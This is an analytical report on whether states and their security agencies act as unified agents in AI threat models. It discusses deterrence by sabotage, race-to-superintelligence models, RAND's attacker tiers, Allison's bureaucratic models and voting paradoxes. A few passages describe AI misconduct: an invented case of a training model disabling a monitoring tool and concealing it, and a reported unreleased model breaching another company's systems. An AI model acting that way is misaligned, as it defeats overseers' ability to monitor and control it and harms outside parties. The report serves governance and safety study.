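# National security bureaucracies as unified agents in AI threat models

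## How AI threat models treat states, and what a unified agent would be

A threat model describes who could cause a harm, what they want, what they can do and how the harm would follow. The term comes from computer security, and researchers who study the dangers of advanced AI now use it too. In many of their threat models, a state is a main actor. For example, China might steal an American company's model, or the United States might race China to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. These models treat a country like a person, with a goal, knowledge and a will. International relations scholars call such a state a "unitary actor". "Unified agent" means the same thing, an actor with one consistent set of goals, whose parts pool their information, carry out orders and are all bound by its promises.

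A state's national security bureaucracy consists of its defence, intelligence, diplomatic and related agencies, plus the staff that coordinates them for the leader. Each agency has its own budget and secrets, and employs people whose careers depend on it. Graham Allison's work on the Cuban missile crisis made famous the view, known as bureaucratic politics, that policy results from bargaining among officials who take positions that reflect their posts and interests. If this view is right, a single set of goals attributed to China may be a poor guide to what its officials do.

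The question becomes more pressing when AI development is state-led, meaning that a government builds, directs or closely steers advanced AI. The government can do this in its own laboratories, as the United States did with the atomic bomb, or through companies. Officials then start to decide how fast to go and how much risk to accept, so it begins to matter which officials make those decisions.

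### The agencies

In the United States, the staff of the president's National Security Council coordinates the other agencies. The Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025, buys and uses military AI. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts communications and breaks into foreign networks, while the CIA recruits human sources. The Department of Energy owns the nuclear weapons laboratories and very large supercomputers. Within the Department of Commerce, the Bureau of Industry and Security licenses exports of AI chips, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The State Department negotiates with other governments. Congress, which is not part of the bureaucracy, controls its funding.

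The Politburo Standing Committee of the Communist Party is at the top of the Chinese state. The Central Military Commission commands the People's Liberation Army, and the Ministry of State Security runs foreign espionage and counter-intelligence. The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates AI services for the public. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the Ministry of Science and Technology promote the AI industry and the research behind it, the National Development and Reform Commission handles economic planning, and the Ministry of Commerce administers export controls. Provincial governments have their own money and goals.

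### Four tests of a unified agent

This report uses four tests to judge whether a collection of bodies like that behaves as one agent. The set was compiled for this report rather than taken from the political science literature.

Agencies have common goals when they rank the possible outcomes in the same order. The US Navy and Air Force did not have common goals in 1949, when admirals publicly attacked the Air Force's B-36 bomber after the Secretary of Defense cancelled the Navy's new supercarrier.

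Shared information means that what one agency knows reaches whoever has to act on it. The CIA learned in March 2000 that Nawaf al-Hazmi, a suspected al-Qaeda member, had flown to Los Angeles, but the FBI did not start looking for him until late August 2001, less than three weeks before he helped hijack an airliner.

Faithful execution means that agencies do exactly what the leader ordered. President Nixon ordered the destruction of America's toxin weapons in 1970, but five years later it came out that a CIA unit had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin.

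A binding commitment is a promise by one part of the government that the other parts, and the next government, also keep. In September 2005, at talks in Beijing, American diplomats agreed to a statement that offered North Korea the prospect of normal relations. Four days earlier, the Treasury had acted against a Macau bank that held about $25 million of North Korean money. North Korea soon stopped attending the talks.

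All four tests are matters of degree. No government or company passes them completely, and neither do most families, so an occasional failure proves little. Which tests a threat model relies on, and how heavily, matters more.

### Deterrence by sabotage

The best-known deterrence model for AI leans on all of them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, proposed what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. (Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang the founder of the data company Scale AI.)

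*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that states are better off sabotaging a rival's bid for superintelligence than waiting for the result. If the rival loses control of the system, everybody's survival is at stake, and if it keeps control, other states are at its mercy. The paper lists their options in order of escalation, starting with espionage. Next comes covert sabotage, in which insiders tamper with a model or its training data, or hackers quietly degrade a training run so that the finished model performs poorly, much as the Stuxnet worm was an attempt to cripple Iran's uranium enrichment from inside. After that come open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, then physical strikes on data centres, and finally threats against assets unrelated to AI.

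Defence against all this looks hopeless to Hendrycks and colleagues. Burying a data centre would make construction take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders and hackers could still get in. Each government can foresee that rivals would disable its project, so none tries to build superintelligence, and its development is delayed. Hendrycks and colleagues think this already describes the situation between the great powers. They don't think a treaty has to come first, because "all that is necessary is that states collectively recognize their strategic situation."

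This is a lot to ask of a state, which has no single mind. For the threat to work, the intelligence service that spots a dangerous training run, the cyber force that could disrupt it and the leader who would give the order need roughly the same picture of the situation. On the other side, the officials in charge of the project have to believe the threat, and somebody has to be able to make them stop. *Superintelligence Strategy* recognises that the arrangement needs upkeep. It proposes making each side's readiness to sabotage common knowledge, with clear steps of escalation, so that nobody misreads a cyberattack as the start of a war. It also wants destabilising AI "restricted to rational actors", which means keeping chips away from rogue regimes and extremist factions. That use of "rational" distinguishes between countries or groups but not between the agencies inside one country.

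*Superintelligence Strategy* does consider actors within the state elsewhere in its argument. It objects to a voluntary moratorium on the grounds that "militaries desire precisely these hazardous capabilities". It warns that officials in a race might accept a double-digit chance of losing control rather than fall behind. In its account of the first atomic test, a single physicist, Arthur Compton, set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million when another physicist, Robert Oppenheimer, asked him. The paper therefore includes generals and officials when explaining why restraint fails, but mostly leaves them out when explaining why deterrence holds. This difference may be justified, but the paper gives no argument for it.

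### Racing, and the case against it

Arguments for a race to superintelligence also treat states as single actors. In 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that the countries with superintelligence would completely dominate those without it, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted a coalition of democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority". That November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence.

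*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) tries to refute the case for racing from that case's own premises. The first premise is that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage. The second is that states are rational, well informed about what superintelligence would mean, and concerned above all with their own survival (defensive realism). Katzke and Futerman "assume (but do not argue for)" these premises.

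Three dangers follow. First, a rival that accepts the premises has good reason to attack the American project before it succeeds. The rival might hold off if it had not noticed the project's importance, but then there would be no race. It might also hold off if the project stayed secret, which is unlikely at that scale, or if it expected to win, which would mean a neck-and-neck race with no time for safety. Second, loss of control becomes more likely and more harmful, because a decisive advantage requires very rapid progress towards a system that can defeat armies. Third, even a perfectly controlled system would give its controllers enormous power over their fellow citizens, which endangers the democracy that the race was meant to protect.

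Katzke and Futerman therefore model the race as a trust dilemma. In their illustrative numbers, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a side that races alone gets 2 and leaves the other with 0. Each side does best by matching the other, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma racing would be the better choice whatever the other side did. In a trust dilemma, the sides race when they lack confidence that the other will hold back, so the remedy is verification and commitments that each side can believe.

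A worked example in the same paper shows how much the argument depends on treating a state as a single actor. The United States is about to build superintelligence and "believes with 90% probability" that it can control it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, and it regards Chinese dominance and loss of control as equally bad. Building therefore carries a 10% chance of the worst outcome and holding back a 20% chance, so it builds. But the engineers, the general who wants the system, the analyst who produced the figure for China and the president could easily have four different estimates of the chance of control, and the decision changes if the estimate used is below 80%.

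The danger to democracy fits the model least well. Katzke and Futerman attribute it to whoever would end up controlling the system, perhaps "part of the US national security establishment", which could then find a coup much easier. They count this as a loss for the country as a whole, but it is more like a gain for the people who end up in charge. If those people also have a say in whether to race, the decision depends on different payoffs from those in the table.

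### A game whose authors list the problem

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose to race or to pause. Each state acts rationally on its preferences about survival, prosperity and its position among other states. The paper finds that a moratorium can serve a state's own interest if that state considers losing control bad enough. Under the heading "Nested games", it acknowledges that it treats nations as rational actors, whereas real policy comes from many people inside each nation who play countless games with one another. Its example is the American election cycle, in which a ruling party that wants to keep the presidency may prefer short-term moves that a rational nation would avoid.

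The limitation affects the paper's argument earlier than its place in the list suggests. The game's outcome depends on how much harm a state thinks losing control would cause, and Roussel and colleagues argue that this perceived harm is growing. Their evidence includes a 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatures, a poll in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction, and President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI safety. This treats the views of scientists, members of the public and one administration as the state's. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. If the order reflected what the United States perceived, that perception changed in a day, without any need for new evidence about AI. Common goals and binding commitments both look weak in this case, and a one-shot game between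 nations cannot represent that weakness.

### States as the top rung of a ladder

Security standards use states as a benchmark for how strong protections must be. The template is RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which deals with theft of the learned parameters that hold a model's abilities. Based on interviews with 32 experts, including six government information security specialists, it lists 38 ways to steal weights and sorts attackers into five tiers of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the tier definitions and applies them to research know-how as well as weights.

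| Tier | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Typical case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 1, with limited expertise | days | up to $1,000 | hobbyist hacker |
| OC2 | 1 capable professional | weeks | up to $10,000 | professional hacker with no special interest in the target |
| OC3 | 10 experienced professionals | months | up to $1 million | criminal group; also an insider with far fewer resources but real access |
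| OC4 | 100, from several professions | a year | up to $10 million | ordinary operation by a leading foreign intelligence agency |
| OC5 | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | years | up to $1 billion | top-priority operation by one of the most capable states |

RAND's researchers rank attackers on "a single scale" that combines money, skill, staff, prior access and infrastructure. The scale has five tiers, OC1 to OC5, and each tier can do everything the lower ones can. The researchers acknowledge that the scale loses detail, and they advise readers to adjust it to the attackers they fear. Five security levels, SL1 to SL5, match the tiers, so a laboratory at SL4 should withstand an OC4 operation.

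As defined, the tiers rank operations, not countries. The same agency can work at OC4 on a normal day and at OC5 when a target becomes a national priority. By these definitions, the leading countries can run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. The tiers therefore treat a state as less of a unified agent than the shorthand "SL5 means China" suggests. But the top tiers do assume that an operation can draw on the whole state, including legal cover, the interception of communications and access that took decades to build. A spy service might perform a tier below its country's reputation if a rival domestic agency holds the intercepts and will not share them.

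AI companies have adopted RAND's security levels but lost some of the nuance. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) aligns its security goals with those levels. It recommends SL3 for models that have substantially sped up AI progress and SL4 for models that could do the work of any of Google's AI research teams at comparable cost. It also adds a "Security Level 2+" against insiders and well-resourced attackers outside government, and treats "well-resourced state actors" as a single category. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* classifies human attackers as state or non-state and as high-skill or low-skill. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* stays closer to RAND's wording and is meant to defend against top-priority operations by "the world's most cyber-capable institutions". According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was rewriting its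 own framework in August 2026 after one of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, recommends that once AI can automate AI research, developers show that no team of users, "including those backed by top-tier states", could use or steal a model to make catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic expects this to require roughly SL4 security. The policy makes an exception for actors under a credible industry-wide safety regime, who need not count as threats to each other's weights. If those actors are companies, the exception depends on auditors. If a state backs one of them, the exception works only if the state meets the test of binding commitments, meaning that a promise by its diplomats or regulators also restrains its spies.

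Anthropic is far more suspicious of its own people. The same recommendations include controls on staff as senior as the chief executive and compartments that limit what any one insider can do. They treat a company as a set of individuals, any of whom might go wrong, but don't distinguish between individuals within a foreign state. The two categories overlap when a foreign intelligence service recruits an employee. In May 2025, Anthropic removed all state-compromised insiders from the scope of its ASL-3 security standard, having previously excluded only the "highly sophisticated" ones, according to its revision log (Anthropic, 2026).

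### Why the simplification may be reasonable

These writers can understand how governments work and still have a decent reason to treat each state as a single agent, partly because it keeps the number of payoffs small. Two states with two choices each produce four outcomes, so a modeller needs eight payoffs. If each state is split into a leader, an army and a spy agency, each with two choices, there are 64 outcomes and 384 payoffs, nearly all of them guesses. Roussel and colleagues warn more generally that added realism can make a model opaque and narrow its use.

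Secrecy is another reason to leave factions out of a model. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Outsiders who cannot see the attacks are unlikely to know which faction in Beijing or Washington argued for them, and a model with an invented faction may be worse than one with none. But secrecy also keeps the parts of a government ignorant of one another. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make compartmentalisation the central principle for protecting AI know-how, so that few people hold the full picture. A state project that followed their advice to the top level would deliberately fail the test of shared information.

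The deepest defence of treating states as unified agents comes from the philosophy of economics. Milton Friedman argued in a 1953 essay, "The Methodology of Positive Economics", that a theory should be judged by its predictions, even if its assumptions are false. For example, one can predict an expert billiards player's shots by assuming that he knows the mathematics of the table, although he doesn't. Kenneth Waltz applied a similar argument to world politics in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He assumed that states are unitary actors that seek at least to survive, and held that competition punishes those that behave otherwise. On this view, an analyst can model China as a single agent without believing that it has a mind, as long as it acts, on the whole, as if it had one.

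This is a serious argument, but it depends on a track record in which many rounds of selection have removed poor performers. The billiards player has taken thousands of shots, and the bad players have given up the game. No state has yet sabotaged a rival's bid for superintelligence or kept a treaty against building one, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn that there may be only one chance to keep control of AI that improves itself. Any support for the "as if" defence therefore has to come from other evidence, such as past crises, older weapons programmes and what agencies are already doing with AI.

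Evidence that the unified-agent assumption produces errors in a known direction would count against it. For instance, governments might leak more than a unified agent would, or carry on with a weapon after the leader has lost interest in it. Evidence that agencies quarrel is not enough, since everyone concedes that they do. If the quarrels only scatter events around what a unified agent would have done, a modeller can keep the assumption and widen the error bars.

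The direction of the error will not always be obvious. An agency that acts without orders makes sabotage more likely than MAIM implies, and one that is slow to carry out orders makes it less likely, so the net effect depends on how often each happens. Some errors are easy to fix. A modeler can move an attacker that cannot pool its resources down a tier, or give a state that wastes effort on internal rivalry a smaller lead in a game. But a table whose only players are two countries cannot represent a coup by the agency that controls the system.

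## Allison's three models of government and their critics

To include agencies in a threat model, an analyst needs a theory of how they jointly produce what outsiders see as a country's action. Most political scientists start from Graham Allison's theory. He set it out in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1968), a RAND paper drawn from his Harvard doctoral thesis, and developed it in a 1969 journal article and a 1971 book, *Essence of Decision*.

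Allison compares foreign policy to a chess game that someone follows on a screen, seeing the moves but not who makes them. The observer would naturally guess that a single player is trying to win. After a few games, the observer might suspect that several organisations each move their own pieces by a fixed routine, or that a group of players with different aims bargain over every move. These three guesses correspond to the rational actor, organisational process and governmental politics models in the 1971 book.

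An invented case helps to distinguish Allison's three models. Suppose a government is training a very capable AI model in its own laboratory. With three weeks of the training run left, a test team reports that the AI model switched off a monitoring tool and then hid what it had done. The question is whether the run stops.

### One warning, three explanations

In the rational actor model, the unit of analysis is a choice by the nation. The nation has one set of goals, one list of options and one estimate of what each option would lead to, and it picks the option with the best consequences. Analysts often work backwards from an act to a goal that would have made it the best choice. The main prediction is that a state becomes less likely to choose an option when the expected consequences of that option get worse. Nuclear deterrence depends on this, because a state that can still retaliate after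 a surprise attack makes the consequences of attacking much worse for the attacker.

For the training run, suppose the government assigns a value of 100 to finishing with a safe model, −1,000 to finishing with a dangerous one, and 60 to halting for two months while a rival gains ground. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, continuing has an expected value of 100(1 − p) − 1,000p, or 100 − 1,100p. Halting is better when p is above about 3.6%. If the rival is closer, so that halting is worth only 20, the threshold doubles to about 7.3%.

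The organisational process model treats government action as the output of organisations rather than as a choice. Allison describes a government as a loose alliance of organisations, each responsible for a narrow set of problems. They handle these problems through standard operating procedures, which are fixed routines for each type of task, whatever the leader intends in a particular case. Leaders can trigger and combine these routines but can rarely invent new ones quickly, so an organisation's current behaviour is the best predictor of what it will do next.

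Allison takes his main illustration from Roberta Wohlstetter's history of Pearl Harbor. By 7 December 1941, the commander of the Pacific Fleet had received a war warning and news that Japanese embassies were destroying their codes, yet the Navy did the same things that day as the day before. Routines also limit a leader's options. In Allison's account, the Tsar could order only full mobilisation or none in 1914, because his army could not carry out a partial one.

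Suppose the AI laboratory has rehearsed stopping a training run for a power failure but not for suspicious behaviour. The warning goes to the office that handles software faults, which asks for a repeat test. The test takes ten days and the result waits for a monthly meeting, by which time the run has ended without anyone deciding to accept the risk. Even if the leader hears about the warning in time, the staff may offer only to continue or cancel the run, because they have no procedure for pausing it and safely storing a half-trained model.

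In the governmental politics model, an action is the outcome of bargaining among officials. Each has a view of the national interest, an agency to defend and career interests. Their power comes partly from formal authority and partly from skill and reputation. The model's best-known prediction is that "where you stand depends on where you sit". Allison's example is the B-36 dispute, in which the Navy's admirals opposed the bomber and the Secretary of the Air Force praised it.

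In this example, the laboratory's director has promised results before a budget vote. The head of testing wants to halt, the intelligence chief thinks a rival is four months behind, and the president wants no public dispute before an election. They agree to continue with the internet connection cut and twice as many people watching, which none of them had proposed. Allison argues more generally that a government can do something that no individual or group in it intended.

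Suppose a rival's intelligence service learns of the warning and sees that the run continued. Using the rational actor model, it would conclude that the government thought the danger was small or badly wanted to win. Following the logic of MAIM, the rival might then threaten sabotage to change the government's calculation. But a threat achieves little if the laboratory has no rehearsed way to stop the run, and the rival might do better to share one. If officials are bargaining with one another, the effect depends on whom the threat helps. It could strengthen the head of testing or let the director accuse her of giving in to foreigners.

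Allison wanted analysts to keep using all three models. He thought organisational process should best explain routine execution, and governmental politics should best explain decisions where there are many options and the players strongly disagree. He also applied all three to a question that was still open, when North Vietnam would surrender. Under the rational actor model, a state surrenders once its losses from fighting outweigh the expected gains, so bombing should hasten surrender. The other two models implied a later surrender, because armies misreport how a war is going and officials who built their careers on the war rarely change their minds. Allison expected Hanoi to surrender only after a change of leaders.

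North Vietnam won, so the question was wrong. The proposition about leaders fits the American side better, since the United States began withdrawing troops in 1969, a few months after Nixon replaced Johnson. That is only one case, and nobody had used the model to predict it.

### Do leaders have to bargain?

The earliest critics thought Allison had made presidents look too weak. In *Are Bureaucracies Important? (Or Allison Wonderland)* (1972), Stephen Krasner objected to the picture of a president trapped by a permanent government. He argued that the president "chooses most of the important players and sets the rules", and that the people he chooses share his values more than a random group would. The president can also force agencies to give him options on any subject he cares about, and even when he isn't paying attention, they have reason to avoid annoying him.

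Robert Art added in 1973 that senior officials often see the world the same way. For example, they were unanimous about using force in Korea and the Dominican Republic, and only one or two advisers questioned it over Cuba and Vietnam. Bargaining explains very little when officials already agree, and Art thought that disagreement among them gives the president more room to do what he wants.

This argument works better for some posts than for others. A president appoints the Secretary of Defense, but the colonel who runs a cyber unit rose through military promotions, and a company's board chooses its chief executive. If a state-led AI project worked through companies, several of the most important people in it would not owe their jobs to the president. Choosing like-minded people also does more to align goals than to spread information, so a loyal director may still not know what the test team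 found.

Krasner also objected that if policy is the product of bureaucracy, voters can't blame anyone for it and leaders have an excuse for their failures. This objection raises a problem with Allison's evidence, though it doesn't show that his model is false. Allison thought documents recorded bargaining poorly, so he relied heavily on accounts from participants, who had a motive to blame the bureaucracy.

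David Welch examined the link between posts and opinions in a 1992 article in *International Security*. If Allison was right, officials' preferences and influence should follow from their posts. Welch found the evidence for this weak. In the missile crisis, the Secretary of Defense began as one of the more cautious advisers, although many of his generals wanted to attack. But Allison had claimed only that posts were a highly reliable guide to officials' positions on "large classes of issues", and his examples were budgets and procurement, so a crisis is a harsh test of his claim. For AI, an official's post is probably a better guide to whether they want control of a new data centre than to whether they would halt a dangerous run.

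### What follows from the assumptions

The most thorough critique, Bendor and Hammond's *Rethinking Allison's Models* (1992), deals mainly with the models' logic rather than the history. It sorts theories of policymaking by four assumptions: whether there is one decision-maker or many, whether multiple decision-makers share goals, whether decision-makers are perfectly rational, and whether they have complete information. Each cell in the table below covers two types of theory, one with complete information and one with incomplete information, for a total of twelve.

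| | Perfectly rational | Imperfectly rational |
|---|---|---|
| One decision-maker | Rational actor | |
| Many, with shared goals | | Organisational process, at first sight |
| Many, with conflicting goals | Governmental politics, on one reading | Organisational process and governmental politics, on a closer reading |

Allison's two alternatives can end up as the same type of theory. His organisations have limited attention and fixed routines, which don't require any conflict, but he also gives them parochial priorities and imperialism. His bargainers make clever strategic calculations in some passages and misunderstand one another in others. If evidence fits such a theory, it is hard to tell which assumption explains the fit.

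Allison's second model, organizational process, is useful for AI threat models because it separates failures of coordination from conflicting goals. Before the September 11 attacks, the CIA and the FBI both already wanted to stop al-Qaeda, so changing their goals would not have fixed their failure to coordinate.

Bendor and Hammond also think Allison made the rational actor too easy to refute. His version faces no uncertainty and no opponent who thinks ahead, and it considers only a single moment in time. Rational choice theory covers uncertainty, strategic opponents and decisions over time. Some AI threat models, including Katzke and Futerman's, also allow for uncertainty and a rival's response, so an argument against Allison's rational actor doesn't necessarily apply to them.

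A unified state can behave erratically on purpose. In one of Bendor and Hammond's games, one side chooses whether to inspect closely and the other whether to cheat. If the inspector always inspects, the other side won't cheat and the inspections are wasted, but if it never inspects, the other side will cheat. The only stable solution is for both to act partly at random. A country that obeys an AI treaty one year and breaks it the next may therefore have quarrelling agencies, or it may have a unified government following this strategy.

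Their most striking result concerns Allison's claim, central to the organisational process model, that organisations follow simple rules and so "simple-minded predictions work best", with next year much like this one. A hypothetical agency inspects a share x of AI projects this year and sets next year's share by a fixed rule, 3.7 × x × (1 − x). An agency might act roughly like this if its inspections created demand for more, but a year of inspecting nearly everything used up its staff and money.

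If an agency starts at 40%, its figures for the following years are 89%, 37%, 86%, 44%, 91% and 29%. The rule fits on one line and involves no chance, yet this year's figure is a poor guide to next year's. Small errors also grow. An agency that started at 41% would be at 83% in the eleventh year, while the one that started at 40% would be at 53%.

Bendor and Hammond use this rule to show that simple rules don't guarantee simple behaviour, and they don't claim that any real agency follows it. The guarantee would hold only if the rules were linear and free of chance, there were no random shocks, and routines could not combine in many ways or create new ones. Allison's forecast may still be right as an observation, since government budgets often change slowly, and he did call such propositions tendencies. But a researcher has to show that it holds for each agency, and few AI agencies are old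 enough to have much of a record.

They also dispute the idea that organisations simply inherit the limits of their members. The Navy's office for the Polaris missile had several teams work separately on the same key component. If each of n independent teams succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Three independent test teams that each catch a dangerous flaw 70% of the time would together catch it 97% of the time. This helps only if one team's warning is enough to stop the run. If all three have to agree, the chance of stopping it falls to 34%. Giving separate bodies the same task can therefore make a government safer, but this depends on who has the power to stop the run.

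Bendor and Hammond's main criticism of the governmental politics model is that Allison confuses different goals with different beliefs. A laboratory's director and its head of testing might both want to avoid disaster but disagree about how likely it is. More tests could settle that disagreement, whereas bargaining would only produce a compromise between a right answer and a wrong one. But more tests won't help if the two disagree because the director mainly wants the budget.

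Hierarchy also plays little part in the model. The political scientist Warner Schilling had already argued that reorganising the armed forces would change which disputes reached the top. Similarly, if the test team reports to the laboratory's director, the director settles the argument about halting, but the president may settle it if the team reports to the president's staff.

Finally, the governmental politics model includes too much. Allison mentions personality, old debts and even the fact that "men's metabolisms differ". Bendor and Hammond object that a model that leaves nothing out can't explain anything, because any outcome will fit it. This is perhaps the most serious problem for AI threat models, because a forecaster who can always find a faction to explain what China did is no better able to predict what it will do next.

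### The 1999 edition

Allison revised the book in 1999 with the historian Philip Zelikow, who had helped edit transcripts of President Kennedy's secret recordings. The revision followed several prominent critiques, including Welch's and Bendor and Hammond's (Hoyt 2000). The new edition kept the three models and again applied each to the missile crisis, but renamed the organisational process model "organisational behaviour". According to the Defense.info review *Crisis Management and Decision-Making*, Allison and Zelikow also present their analysis as a guide to decisions below the level of grand strategy, such as those inside military organisations.

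In *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2000), the historian Barton Bernstein accepted that Allison's book had been influential, but argued that the revision neither explained the crisis nor resolved some of the original conceptual problems. The models may still be useful as lists of questions, such as whether anybody has rehearsed a halt, but using them to estimate the probability of a halt is much harder to justify.

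### When agencies should matter more

In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Bureaucratic Politics* (War on the Rocks, 2019), former State Department planner Andrew Imbrie proposed four conditions that affect how much agencies shape policy. He expected bureaucratic politics to matter less in a crisis, when agencies defer to the president. It should matter more while officials are drawing up options and carrying out decisions than when the leader sets the agenda or picks an option. It should also matter more when career staff make the decisions than when political appointees do, and more on the division of scarce resources than on the use of force.

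In 2019, Imbrie thought the conditions all made bureaucratic politics likely to shape AI policy. There was no immediate crisis. About 20 countries had published AI strategies, so the work had moved on to the details of implementation. Few leaders understood the technology, which left more to career experts. The main problem was how to divide money, and the Pentagon planned to spend less than $1 billion on AI in its 2020 budget.

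The four conditions don't contradict one another, since each describes a tendency with other things equal. But Imbrie doesn't weight them, and if each is answered yes or no, all four point the same way in only two of the 16 possible combinations. The table applies them to some decisions that matter in AI threat models. "More" means that bureaucratic politics should matter more.

| Decision | Crisis or calm | Stage | Who decides | Type of issue |
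|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing AI chips among agencies | Calm: more | Drawing up options: more | Mostly career staff: more | Resources: more |
| Ordering sabotage of a rival's training run | Crisis: less | Choosing: less | Leader and appointees: less | Force: less |
| Carrying out the sabotage | Crisis: less | Implementation: more | Career officers: more | Force: less |
| Halting a run at home after a warning | Crisis, if the leader hears of it | Choosing, then implementation: mixed | Engineers and officials: unclear | Safety against speed: unclear |

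The conditions work well for the chips and for the order to sabotage. They are inconclusive for the sabotage itself, and they barely fit the halt. Engineers at a private laboratory are neither career officials nor political appointees, and Imbrie himself noted that most AI research took place in companies and universities. Whether a crisis occurs may depend on whether a junior official passes on the warning.

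Several of the conditions may reflect how much attention the leader pays. Imbrie makes this link for force, which he expects to engage the "time and attention of chief executives". A 1975 study by Kohl, which Bendor and Hammond cite, found that bureaucratic politics flourished mostly when the president and his aides paid little attention to an issue or had no clear preference. If attention is what matters, the four conditions are not independent evidence, and adding up the columns would count some of it twice.

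A leader's attention has less effect on implementation, because even a leader who cares intensely about an operation depends on existing people and procedures. Allison deliberately chose a case that should have suited the rational actor model, because a small group was deciding under an extreme threat. If Imbrie is right about crises, failing to find bureaucratic politics there would be weak evidence about ordinary years, when governments buy chips, write test procedures and decide who may stop a training run.

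## What formal theory says about agencies acting as one

Allison's models mix several assumptions, as Bendor and Hammond objected, but researchers can change one assumption at a time in a mathematical model. Four results from such models bear on whether a group of agencies can act as one. In all four, each agency acts sensibly by its own standards, and in two the agencies even have the same goals.

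### Three options and no favourite

Suppose three agencies have to settle their country's approach to advanced AI. The government could build it in its own laboratories (B), contract with companies (C) or pause (P). The defence ministry ranks these B-C-P, because it wants to control the technology but would rather buy it than go without. The economics ministry ranks them C-P-B, because it wants the business to go to companies and thinks a government monopoly would be worse than a pause. The security service ranks them P-B-C, because it would prefer that nobody built such a system but, if somebody must, wants the work done in government laboratories.

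If the agencies vote on two options at a time, B beats C with the support of the defence ministry and the security service, and C beats P with the support of the two ministries. But P beats B with the support of the economics ministry and the security service, so the results form a cycle. Whatever policy the government adopts, two of the three agencies want to replace it. The Marquis de Condorcet described cycles like this in 1785.

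The order of the votes then decides the outcome. If the agencies choose between B and C first and compare the winner with P, they pause. If they start with C and P, they build in-house, and if they start with P and B, they contract. The option introduced last always wins, which gives a lot of power to whoever sets the agenda. A foreign analyst who saw only the final decision might conclude that the country wanted a pause, even though a different order of votes would have produced a different decision.

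The economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether a better procedure could avoid this. He set five conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains. The procedure must work for any rankings the agencies hold, and it must always produce a ranking, never a cycle. If every agency prefers one option to another, the collective ranking must agree. No single agency may get its way on every pair of options regardless of what the others want. The collective ranking of two options may depend only on how the agencies rank those two. Arrow proved that with three or more options, no procedure meets all five conditions.

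A points system shows how hard the last condition is to meet. If each agency's first choice gets two points and its second choice gets one, every option in the example gets three points, so the result is a tie instead of a cycle. If the defence ministry then becomes more favourable to a pause and switches to B-P-C, P wins with four points and B leads C by three to two. No agency has changed its mind about B against C, the two ways of building, but the ministry's new view of pausing has changed their ranking. Systems like this also give voters a reason to lie about their preferences, for instance by placing a rival's favourite last.

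Cycles need not be common. Of the 216 possible combinations of rankings, 12 produce a cycle, so agencies that chose their rankings at random would produce one about 5.6% of the time. Real rankings aren't random, and in 1948 Duncan Black identified a pattern that rules cycles out. An odd number of voters will never produce one if the options lie along a single line and each voter likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. If the three options run P, C, B in order of speed, the two ministries fit Black's pattern, but the security service doesn't, because its second choice is at the opposite end from its first. If the service cared only about speed, it would rank P-C-B, and contracting would beat both alternatives.

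Agencies are therefore more likely to cycle between options when they judge them on different grounds, such as speed and security, than when they disagree about how much of one thing to have. A dispute over how many chips to export should be less prone to cycles than a dispute over who should own a laboratory.

A leader who decides alone removes the cycle, because the government's ranking is then the leader's. Arrow's term for such a leader is a dictator, but he was thinking of citizens, who have a claim to an equal say, and nobody thinks a ministry has the same claim against an elected president. His theorem is therefore a weak argument against treating a state as unified on questions its leader personally settles. It is a stronger argument when the leader leaves questions to the agencies or when the leadership is itself a committee.

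### Agreed reasons and a rejected conclusion

Agencies that want the same thing can still disagree about the facts. Suppose three agencies agree that their government should sabotage a rival's AI project if and only if the rival is close to superintelligence and sabotage would work. They judge the matter as follows.

| | Is the rival close to superintelligence? | Would sabotage work? | Should we sabotage? |
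|---|---|---|---|
| Agency 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Agency 2 | yes | no | no |
| Agency 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Although each agency's judgments are consistent, the majority judgments are inconsistent, because most agencies accept each of the two reasons for sabotage but most reject sabotage. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had already noticed it in courts, where most judges may find that a contract was valid and most may find that the defendant's conduct would breach it, but most find the defendant not liable.

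List and Pettit also give an example in which majority views conflict with a unanimous vote. Three workers consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Majorities agree that the danger is serious, that the device would work and that they could bear the loss, but all three vote against buying it because each doubts a different one of these claims.

The dilemma can also develop across decisions made at different times. A political party might vote in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, then have to decide in September whether to cut other spending. Similarly, a government that approves an intelligence assessment in one month and a military one in another can commit itself to a conclusion that most of its agencies oppose.

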